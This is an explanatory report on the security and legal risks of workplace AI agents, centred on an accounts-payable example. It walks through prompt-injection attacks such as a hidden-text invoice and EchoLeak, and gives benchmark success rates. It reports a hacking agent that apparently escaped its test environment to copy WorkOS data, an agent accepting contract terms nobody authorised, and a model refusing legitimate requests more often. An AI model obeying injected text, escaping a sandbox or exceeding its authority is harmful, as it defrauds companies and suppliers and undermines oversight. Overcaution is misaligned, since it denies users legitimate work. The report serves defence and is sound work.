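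Coding agents have leaked data similarly. Corvin (2026) reports in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that agents put more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 technology firms into public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. Programmers routinely take screenshots and upload files as part of their work.

The analyst can close most routes by restricting the agent's outgoing email. The agent could be allowed to draft emails but not send them, or to send them only to the address on each supplier's record. The second option works only if the agent also loses permission to edit the record, because it can overwrite that address and did so in its ordinary morning run.

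### Agents that outlast their builder

When the analyst leaves the company, IT disables the analyst's account. If the agent depends on that account, it will probably stop, and the company may first learn of the agent when suppliers complain about late payments. If the agent uses a static key or a separate account, it may continue paying invoices under rules that nobody maintains. Microsoft describes an agent without an active owner as "orphaned". It also warns about dormant agents, which nobody uses but can still run if someone calls them.

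The simplest fix is to name a second owner for each agent from the start and add agents to the checklist for departing staff. The manager can then transfer each agent or switch it off. Switching it off includes cancelling its credentials with the company that issued them. Composio tells customers that deleting a connection on its platform doesn't guarantee the token stops working. Somebody also has to stop any agents it started, because they may keep running after it has gone.

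### The joint guidance of the six agencies

The six agencies, including CISA and one other American agency, released their joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

| Risk category | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker uses a procurement agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments |
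| Design and configuration | A customer support agent relies on cached permissions after an attacker compromises its scheduling component |
| Behaviour | An agent that installs software updates also deletes firewall logs, because an insider slipped this into the request |
| Structural | Agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until systems strain, then accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment or a record, and nobody can work out which one caused the error |

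The procurement scenario combines several of the faults above. To reduce friction, an organisation gives its agent broad access and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access. Because a trusted agent performed every action, the logs look legitimate and the attack takes longer to detect.

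Vetting the tool might have prevented the attack, but narrower permissions would have limited the damage no matter which tool the attacker compromised. That is a good reason to correct broad access first.

The categories overlap. The agencies list the deleted firewall logs under behaviour, but the agent could delete them only because it had write access across the file system. It was also a confused deputy, because it used that access for someone outside the privileged IT group. The categories are more useful as a checklist for reviewing an agent than for counting incidents, and the guidance gives no estimate of how often any of them occurs.

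### Connectors and tools open to the internet

Several research groups have measured one misconfiguration by looking for MCP servers that anyone on the internet can reach. A server on the analyst's own laptop normally can't be reached this way. The risk arises when a builder moves a server to a cloud hosting service, perhaps so that colleagues can use it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that common hosting services give each server a public address without requiring a login. Unless the builder adds a login, anyone who finds the address can list the server's tools and call them.

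*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 41% required no authentication, 29% used static keys or tokens, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. It exposed more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses, to anyone who connected. The researchers reported the flaw to the affected party, and it is now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-61510.

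In Padilla's figures from July 2026, 92% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, including servers protected by static keys. Zhou and colleagues' figure on the same measure is 70%, and the difference may come from how each study found and selected its servers. Padilla also found that 42% of the servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared three days later, so a company that scans its own network every few months could miss many short-lived servers.

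OAuth alone doesn't make a server secure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* is the best source on what these servers offer. On 28 April 2026 it counted 12,520 reachable services, including 1,056 for querying databases, 145 for email and similar messages, 36 for billing and invoicing, and 9 for processing payments. By 6 May the total had passed 21,000, but much of the increase probably came from better scanning, because Censys had only started collecting data on 24 April. Censys read the servers' lists of tools but never ran the tools, so it doesn't know how many would have worked. It also suspected that one of the most alarming servers, which appeared to offer a company's production passwords, was a decoy.

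The developer infrastructure company WorkOS had a similar exposure in October 2026, with an internal sales tool that was not itself an agent. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), the intruder was a security researcher's AI hacking agent, which the researcher said had escaped from a test environment. The tool was open to requests from the internet and accepted a predictable credential intended only for development. The agent first got in on 25 October. On 30 October, with no limit on how fast it could make requests, it copied records in bulk, including customers' contact details, summaries of sales calls and excerpts from Slack conversations. WorkOS noticed only afterwards, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system.

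WorkOS took the tool off the internet the same day and had replaced or cancelled the credentials by 31 October. On 31 October it also blocked outside access to all its internally developed tools. On 3 November it began regularly testing its own systems with the same hacking software.

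## Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

An agent with sensible permissions can still do damage if someone gets its model to misuse them. In a jailbreak, the user writes input that gets the model to disregard its rules. In a prompt injection, the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email or an invoice, and the user may not know.

A colleague in accounts payable could jailbreak the analyst's agent by persuading it to queue a payment that its instructions forbid. An outsider could do the same if the analyst connected the agent to a supplier chat window. Prompt injection can work without a conversation, through instructions placed in material the agent reads. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and web pages among the possible places. Connectors are also a risk. The Australian Signals Directorate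 and its partner agencies warn that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

The company can usually trace a jailbreak to the account that sent the messages, but after a prompt injection its records may show only an innocent colleague's request or an unattended run.

Vendors define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, and "indirect" prompt injection for hidden instructions in third-party content. It uses "jailbreak" for prompts that try to get harmful help from the model. For an agent that reads email from strangers, the relevant figure is the one for indirect prompt injection.

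### Why models confuse instructions with data

The model receives the analyst's instructions, the supplier's email and the contents of the attachment as one long text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the builder's instructions priority over anything in an email. But the markers are part of the same text, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the wrong part.

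Databases had a similar weakness. If a programmer pasted a customer's name into a command, the database could run any command hidden in the name. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never executes the name. A language model has no such separate input for data.

Even perfect labels wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent's job is to act on requests in emails. An invoice states how much to pay, by when, and which reference to quote, and the agent should usually follow it. Even a request to use a new bank account may be legitimate. The model has to judge whether the sender is entitled to request the change, and it often can't determine that from the text.

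### A malicious invoice, step by step

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in the pump supplier's name. The visible page looks normal, but the file also contains text that a person wouldn't notice, written for any agent that reads it. That text asks the agent to replace the supplier's bank details with the fraudster's and to email the supplier records to an outside address. The attack could fail at any of these points:

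1. The email has to reach the agent. A mail filter may quarantine it, or the company may let the agent open mail only from addresses on file. Neither is much help if the fraudster has broken into the supplier's real mailbox.
2. The attachment tool has to pass the hidden text to the model. A tool that returned only the invoice number, order number and amount would leave it out.
3. The model has to follow the text. The best models of late 2026 usually don't.
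4. The agent's login has to allow changes to bank details.
5. The email tool has to accept an address of the fraudster's choosing, which it won't if the analyst has limited outgoing email to addresses the agent can't edit.
6. Thursday's payment has to go out before anyone notices the new bank details. A colleague who has to approve it could phone the supplier on a known number.

In the agent as the analyst first built it, the model's own resistance is the only dependable obstacle on that list. The others depend on the company's mail filter and on whether somebody happens to check the payment queue before Thursday.

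A successful attack may also leave the ordinary work looking fine. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. An invoice agent hijacked this way would still match the order, queue the payment and send the usual email.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This finding doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

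### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The fraudster could steal the supplier records because the agent had access to private data, read untrusted content and could send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops the theft. For example, an outsider can't reach the model if the agent reads only the company's own files, and can't get the records if the agent has no way to send them.

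The resulting design rule is that no agent should have all three unless a person supervises it. Meta's 2025 version, the "Agents Rule of Two", extends the third condition to cover changing things as well as sending data. That version suits the accounts-payable agent better, because a fraudster can redirect a payment without any data leaving the company.

Builders can easily overlook some of the ways data can leave an agent. A web search sends the search terms to another company. Loading an image from an outside server sends that server the image's address, which can itself contain data.

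EchoLeak was a flaw in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an outsider steal confidential data. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could pull in that email along with internal files, and put confidential text into an image address that the employee's software loaded automatically. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) notes that the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

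No employee had misconfigured anything in that case. Copilot was designed to read both internal files and mail from strangers, so a company can't assume that a well-known product follows the rule.

Limiting the agent to drafting emails would also satisfy the rule. Splitting the work between an agent that reads the mailbox and one that holds the supplier records is less reliable, because any free text the first agent passes to the second may contain the fraudster's instructions.

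### Measured success rates

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in 2025 in which almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 leading models and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. On average, 5.7% of direct attacks and 27.1% of indirect attacks succeeded. When the attack aimed at an action the agent should have refused to take, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones.

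Those averages can't be shares of all attempts, because 62,000 out of 1.8 million is only 3.4%. They support the finding that hidden instructions worked more often than direct requests, but they are weaker evidence of how likely a single attempt was to succeed. On a set of attacks from the contest, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten queries.

The best models have improved much since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks per query in tests with an automated attacker, up from 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan also tested it on 1,810 attacks from public contests, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer.

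*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from another security company, PromptArmor, is closer to office work. It plants attacks in long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the original 21 models.

| Test | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks, per query | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
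| Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |
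| PromptArmor's office tasks | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

The small differences near the top of PromptArmor's ranking mean little, because the margin of error is 3.8 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.2 for Claude Fable 5.2. The two may be equally resistant. The large differences are real, and newer models aren't always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than the earlier Kimi K3, at 50.0% against 31.4%. Cheaper models may also give less protection than the flagship. Cross reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. If the tests were the same, it failed about fourteen times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

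None of these figures is the chance that a typical malicious email will work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a similar benchmark, which researchers built from a public competition by taking up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and harmful behaviour. Every attack in such a set has already worked on some model, so a clumsy fraudster would do worse, but a skilled one could do better by writing new attacks for a particular agent. PromptArmor sells security services and advertises how well its attacks work on leading models, so it has a reason to prefer hard tests.

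Easy tests are a bigger problem for a company choosing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to an earlier system card, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a perfect score against known attacks through connectors, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against a version of that model 27.0% of the time. By September, OpenAI had dropped the connector test because it was too easy for recent models. A buyer who sees a nearly perfect score should ask whether the attacks were new and how many tries the attacker had.

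*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the new version of this public contest focuses on agents and offers $300,000 in prizes. In a round held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan's contests collect both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so these figures shouldn't be taken as rates for hidden instructions alone.

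### What a low rate means over many attempts

The chance that at least one attack succeeds grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of an error grows over a run. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. OpenAI's figure of 99.79% gives *p* = 0.0021. At that rate, one malicious invoice would have a 0.2% chance of working, 100 would have a 19% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 would have an 88% chance.

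A fraudster can also send one email to each of 10,000 companies with similar agents, at almost no cost. On average, about 21 of those emails would succeed (10,000 × 0.0021), even if the attempts aren't independent.

Repeated attempts against a single company probably succeed less often than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reports that, in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a screen without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 90% after only 12. The gap is probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones and achieve little in the rest. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

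A company won't know whether its agent is one of the easy targets until somebody tests it. Attackers can also learn between attempts, which the formula doesn't account for. The accounts-payable agent helps them by emailing the supplier a payment date, which confirms that it processed the invoice.

### Defences and their costs

A filter is a separate program, often another model, that looks for suspicious instructions before the agent reads them or checks the agent's output afterwards. Filters are easy to add, and some platforms include them. In the Opus 4.6 screen-control test, safeguards cut the chance that an attack succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker would still succeed more often than not.

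Filters also stop legitimate mail. If one invoice in 10,000 were malicious and a filter wrongly held 2% of the rest, the accounts-payable team would have to clear about 200 harmless invoices for every malicious one it received. After a few months, someone may well release a malicious invoice without reading it.

Developers can also train the model itself to resist such attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that finds weaknesses so the company can fix them before release. OpenAI credits this approach for much of GPT-6 Astra's resistance, and the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks suggests the improvement isn't limited to OpenAI's own tests.

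Training agents on more attacks can make them easier to hijack, according to research reported by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack, repeated with small changes. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that attackers who adapt to a published defence can get past it, whether it is a filter or a trained model.

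Training can also make a model too cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses malicious cyber-related requests much more reliably, but also refuses legitimate ones more often. An overcautious invoice agent might ignore a supplier's genuine request to correct a purchase order number.

The strongest designs keep untrusted text away from whatever decides on actions. In the running example, a model with no tools would read the invoice and fill in a form with the invoice number, order number, amount and due date. Ordinary software would reject any entry in the wrong format, such as a sentence in the amount field. A second program, which never sees the invoice, would then match the form to the order and queue the payment to the bank account already on file. The hidden text might still corrupt the form, but it couldn't add a step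 to the process.

That design doesn't stop ordinary fraud. A false amount fits the form as well as a true one, so the software still has to check every amount against the order and the delivery record. The form also has no room for a note explaining a partial delivery or a disputed charge, so a person has to deal with those invoices. If the analyst adds a free-text "comments" field and lets the second program's model read it, the fraudster can again send instructions to that model.

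Restrictions on the agent's outgoing connections cost less to set up and work with any model. *Prompt Injection Evals* (Mikhalev, 2026) tested six models under the same restrictions, and no data left the company. This was one engineer's test, but the reasoning is sound because a blocked address stays blocked even when the model has been fooled.

How much usefulness an agent loses through separation depends on its job. Most invoices have the same few fields, so the analyst would lose little by using a form and passing unusual ones to a colleague. An assistant that has to answer any email would lose most of its value. That kind of agent is safer with no access to payments or supplier records, and with a person sending its replies.

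## When an agent's act counts as the company's own

Software is not a legal person, so an AI agent can't own money, make a contract for itself or be a defendant. When the accounts-payable agent pays the wrong supplier or agrees to something in an email, a court has to decide whose act that was, a step lawyers call attribution. It works differently in contract cases, where someone wants to hold the company to a deal, and in tort cases, where someone wants compensation for harm caused by a wrong such as negligence.

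American courts have decided very little about AI agents. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* notes that courts haven't settled whether a company is liable when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Most answers have to come from older law.

### An email that accepts new terms

Suppose the pump supplier emails the shared mailbox in December. From January, it wants payment within 15 days instead of 30 and a commitment to buy at least 200 pumps a year ($24,000 at $120 each). In return it offers 3% off every invoice, and it asks for a reply to confirm. The analyst told the agent to answer suppliers' emails but never mentioned contract terms. The agent replies that the company accepts, and nobody at the company reads either message.

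Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (U.S. Code, 2011), a contract doesn't lose its effect solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, so a company can't escape a deal merely because a program wrote the acceptance. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing the action at the time, and the law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this definition is broad enough for modern AI agents. The act covers sales of goods but not bank transfers governed by the commercial code.

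State law goes further. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Illinois version, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Automated transaction*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did, and allows an electronic agent to form one with a person. Proving that nobody read the email therefore does not help the company.

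But E-SIGN protects such a contract only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie reads this as leaving courts to decide when attribution is appropriate. Courts could borrow from agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. An agent in this older sense can bind the person or company it represents, called the principal, in three ways.

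The first is actual authority, which the principal gives to the agent. Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, suggests that a company could give an AI agent express authority through instructions and settings, and implied authority by repeatedly letting it do a kind of task without intervening. The analyst gave no instruction about contract terms, and probably couldn't have given a valid one, because an employee who isn't allowed to renegotiate supply contracts can't authorize software to do so. The answer might change if purchasing managers had watched the agent accept new terms for months and left it running.

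Apparent authority depends on what the supplier could reasonably believe because of the company's own conduct. The company let the agent answer from an official mailbox, and suppliers had been getting accurate replies from it, so the supplier had fairly reasonable grounds to believe a reply about payment dates. A commitment to buy $24,000 of pumps a year normally comes from a purchasing department, so the supplier would find it harder to justify relying on that part.

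Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that businesses should be liable for chatbot promises on this basis, because customers can't tell which promises the business has authorised. The opening example is a hard case for that view. A customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and raise it to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The business cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the account mentions no court case. Someone who needs an hour to persuade a chatbot to make an offer has good reason to doubt that the owner would agree to it. A supplier who jailbroke the accounts-payable agent would have the same reason for doubt.

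The third way is ratification. If the company learns what the agent agreed to and knowingly keeps the benefit, a court may treat the deal as authorised from the start. Taking the 3% discount in January without knowing about the email shouldn't count as ratification, but taking it in February, after a manager has read the email and decided to say nothing, probably would. To avoid this, the company should object and stop taking the discount as soon as it finds the email.

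The law of mistake helps the company less. The uniform act lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the program gave no chance to correct it and the individual acts promptly. That protects a supplier's clerk who types 2,000 instead of 200, but not a company whose program made the error. The company has to rely on ordinary contract law, which generally releases a party from its own mistake only if the other side knew or had reason to know of it, or if enforcement would be unconscionable.

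In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two parties' trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The Court of Appeal considered what the winning side's programmer had known when writing the program, found no knowledge of any mistake, and upheld the trades. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to an agent that uses a language model, because there may be no programmer who considered the terms the agent would accept.

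UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under it, a party couldn't rely on an automated system's action if that party knew or should have known that the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it. For example, a supplier who hid a purchase commitment in a routine email, hoping that a program would accept it, couldn't enforce the commitment. The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

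On these facts, the company has a good chance of getting out of the 200-pump commitment if it objects promptly. It would have a weaker case if the supplier had asked only for earlier payment.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

Courts have said more about chatbots that give false information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

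In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation through its chatbot and awarded C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

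Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and commentators often attribute that claim to the airline itself.

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision and doesn't bind other courts. An employee represented the airline, which supplied no information about how its chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, so a company with evidence of thorough testing could at least argue that it had taken such care. The tribunal didn't decide that the chatbot had made a binding promise.

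In LG München I (2026), a judgment dated 28 May, a regional court in Munich granted two related publishing companies an interim injunction over Google's AI summaries. When one publisher's name was searched together with the German word for a scam, the summaries presented the suspicion of a scam as true. They linked the publisher to companies with which it had no connection, and none of the cited pages made that link.

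The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms. Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links, but the court held that users' chance to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it.

The court ordered Google not to repeat the statements but awarded no damages. German law requires no proof of fault for this kind of injunction. Because the publishers had already complained to Google, the court did not decide whether a duty to check might begin only after a complaint. The publishers lost on two of the statements they challenged, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Google said it would appeal, Security Management reports.

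Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, goes too far in concluding that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now owns what the system produces. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a case in which a Berlin regional court refused to treat similar summaries as Google's own commercial communication. The court ruled on 1 June, four days after the Munich decision. The case was about trademarks and unfair competition, and the summaries pointed users to cheap imitations of branded perfumes.

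SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) suggests that the two rulings may be compatible. The Berlin summaries stayed close to the search results below them, while the Munich ones added new claims and advice. If that is the distinction, the accounts-payable agent is more like the Munich summaries, because a supplier who gets an email from a customer's accounts department reads it as the customer's own statement rather than a summary of other people's websites.

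A German case from May 2026 is closer to the running example. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic medicine company whose chatbot had described its two directors as specialist surgeons. Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had built it from accurate material. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, and describes the ruling as consistent with *Moffatt*.

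The Hamm court found that the company had enough control, pointing to how easily it had fixed the problem after a complaint by adding an instruction to the chatbot and a filter for the word "specialist". An employer that builds on someone else's model can't influence the model's algorithms, which mattered in Munich, but it does have this kind of control. The ruling isn't final either, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, as CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) records.

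All of these cases are about information given to the public. They make it hard for a company to blame the software, but they don't settle whether an agent's acceptance of new terms binds its owner.

### Who is at fault when an agent does harm

Suppose the agent emails a supplier's bank details to a stranger, who uses them to take money from the supplier's account. To win in negligence, the supplier would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. Courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss between businesses that could have dealt with the matter in their contract. A supplier whose only complaint is late payment would normally sue on the contract instead.

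The supplier could argue negligence in two ways. One is vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Software isn't an employee, and the law has no settled way to treat it as negligent, so the supplier would look for a careless employee. The obvious candidate is the analyst, who gave the agent access to every supplier's record and let it send email without restriction.

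A company can also be liable for its own negligence. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to examine how the company chose its AI vendor, tested the agent, monitored its output, kept people involved and responded to incidents. A company could be negligent even if the analyst did nothing wrong, for example if the analyst asked IT to review the agent and IT had nobody to do it. The firm also expects the standard to rise, so loose supervision that seems reasonable today may look negligent once better practice is common.

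#### Builders who break the AI policy

A written ban on unapproved agents usually won't protect a company from vicarious liability, because employers have long been liable for staff who do their jobs in a forbidden way. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus despite written instructions not to, and the company was liable because he was doing its business. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, excludes an employee's act from vicarious liability only when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve the employer at all.

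An analyst who breaks the policy to get invoices paid faster is still trying to serve the employer, unlike one who builds an agent to divert payments to a private account. The UK Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2020, when it held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had leaked colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge.

German tort law is more favorable to employers. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, an employer can escape liability for a worker's wrongful act by proving that it chose and supervised the worker with proper care. An enforced policy would be useful evidence of that care. In any country, however, a policy that the company does not enforce could hurt its defense, because it shows that the company knew about the risk.

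#### Attackers and the chain of causation

If the leak began with hidden instructions in an invoice, the company will argue that the fraudster caused the loss. A third party's deliberate crime can break the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm that follows. But American courts generally don't accept this defense when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. For example, a caretaker who leaves a building unlocked can't avoid liability for a theft by blaming the burglar.

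By December 2026 a company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an attack using hidden instructions, because model makers publish how often such attacks succeed and six national cybersecurity agencies have warned about agents that follow these instructions. The company is in a better position if the attacker used a flaw that nobody outside the vendor could have known about, as with EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

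When the fraudster diverts a payment, the supplier can usually still demand its money, because the company has paid the wrong person. The supplier may lose that right if the fraudster broke into its own mailbox. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker used a car dealer's email account to redirect a buyer's payment. A federal appeals court sent the case back for trial on which of the two businesses had been better placed to prevent the fraud. A buyer would have a weak case under that test if its agent had changed the bank details without anyone phoning the supplier.

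#### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The employer and the analyst both used the accounts-payable agent, so the law would cover either of them.

AB 316 doesn't make a company liable every time its agent does damage. The supplier still has to prove its case, and Baker McKenzie points out that the company can use other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of blame that belongs to others). For example, the company could show that the stranger got the bank details elsewhere, or that the supplier ignored its bank's warnings.

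Foreseeability will be the difficult defence. A company cannot argue that it isn't responsible because the model acted by itself, but it can argue that no careful company could have predicted what happened. Courts will have to separate these two arguments, even though the model's autonomy may be the reason nobody could predict the outcome. A company will probably do better with evidence of what it tested and knew than with general statements about how unpredictable models are.

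### How much care is reasonable

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) times the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*. If the precaution would prevent only part of the expected harm, its burden is compared with that part.

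Suppose the accounts-payable agent takes 20,000 actions a year, 0.05% of them are harmful, and each harmful action costs $4,000. The company should expect 10 harmful actions a year, with a total loss of $40,000. An approval gate, which makes the agent wait until a person approves its next action, would cost $15,000 a year and stop 80% of the harm. It would prevent $32,000 of loss a year, more than it costs, so a company that did without it would be negligent by this test.

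Whether the gate is worth its cost depends heavily on the error rate. With five harmful actions a year it still would be (5 × $4,000 × 0.8 = $16,000), but with four it wouldn't ($12,800). A company that has never counted its agent's errors doesn't know whether the gate is worth paying for.

It also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a smaller gate covering only new bank details and large payments would cost $5,000 and prevent 60% of the harm.

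| Precaution (illustrative) | Yearly cost | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Smaller gate | $5,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 |
| Full gate | $15,000 | $8,000 | $23,000 |

Moving from the smaller gate to the full one costs another $10,000 but prevents only another $8,000 in losses, so a company with the smaller gate could argue that it had taken reasonable care. A company with no gate couldn't argue this, since either gate would have been worth buying.

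Courts rarely have figures this exact, and judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonable person would do, without giving them a formula. It is also debatable whose losses count. If the company suffers three quarters of each $4,000 loss, the full gate saves outsiders only $8,000 a year. A supplier might then struggle to show that the company owed it a $15,000 precaution, even though the company should want one to reduce its own losses.

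### Tool, agent or strict liability

Under nearly every theory, the company is responsible when the accounts-payable agent does what the analyst told it to do. The theories differ on surprising acts, such as accepting the purchase commitment, and on harm that occurs even though the company took reasonable care.

One view is that an AI agent is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the result. The official commentary on the uniform act takes this position, though it allows that courts might adapt if programs came to act autonomously. The Hamm court reasoned similarly. This view is simple, and it stops companies from avoiding liability by blaming their software. But if courts applied it strictly to contracts, it would bind the company to almost anything the agent wrote, including terms that no sensible supplier would expect an accounts department to accept.

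In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) prefers to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, as if the company had hired people to do the work. Schneier argues that companies would otherwise have an incentive to replace staff with software just to avoid paying for mistakes. For contracts, this approach seems better than treating AI agents as tools, because apparent authority protects a supplier who reasonably relies on it but not one who exploits an obvious error.

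The analogy is weaker in tort. Agency normally requires the agent's consent, which software can't give. Venable adds that a human agent who exceeds their authority can be personally liable, but a program that does so has no assets and can't be sued. To hold a company liable for its software as it would be for an employee, a court also needs a way to judge what the software did. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), propose objective standards of conduct that don't depend on intent. For the accounts-payable agent, the court might ask whether a careful clerk would have sent that email. The company could then be liable even if the analyst had built the agent well.

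Strict liability would make the company pay for any harm its agent causes, however careful the company was. Some product liability law already does this for defective products. The main argument for it is that reasonable care can't remove the risk. In the example, two harmful actions a year get past the full gate, and under a negligence rule the suppliers harmed may have to bear the loss.

Strict liability wouldn't change which gate the company should buy, because the company would still want the lowest total cost. But it would give the company a reason to consider how much it uses the agent. With the full gate, the remaining expected loss is $8,000, or 40 cents per action. A company that has to pay for all of it would stop using the agent for actions worth less than 40 cents, while a company liable only for negligence could ignore the part of the loss that falls on others.

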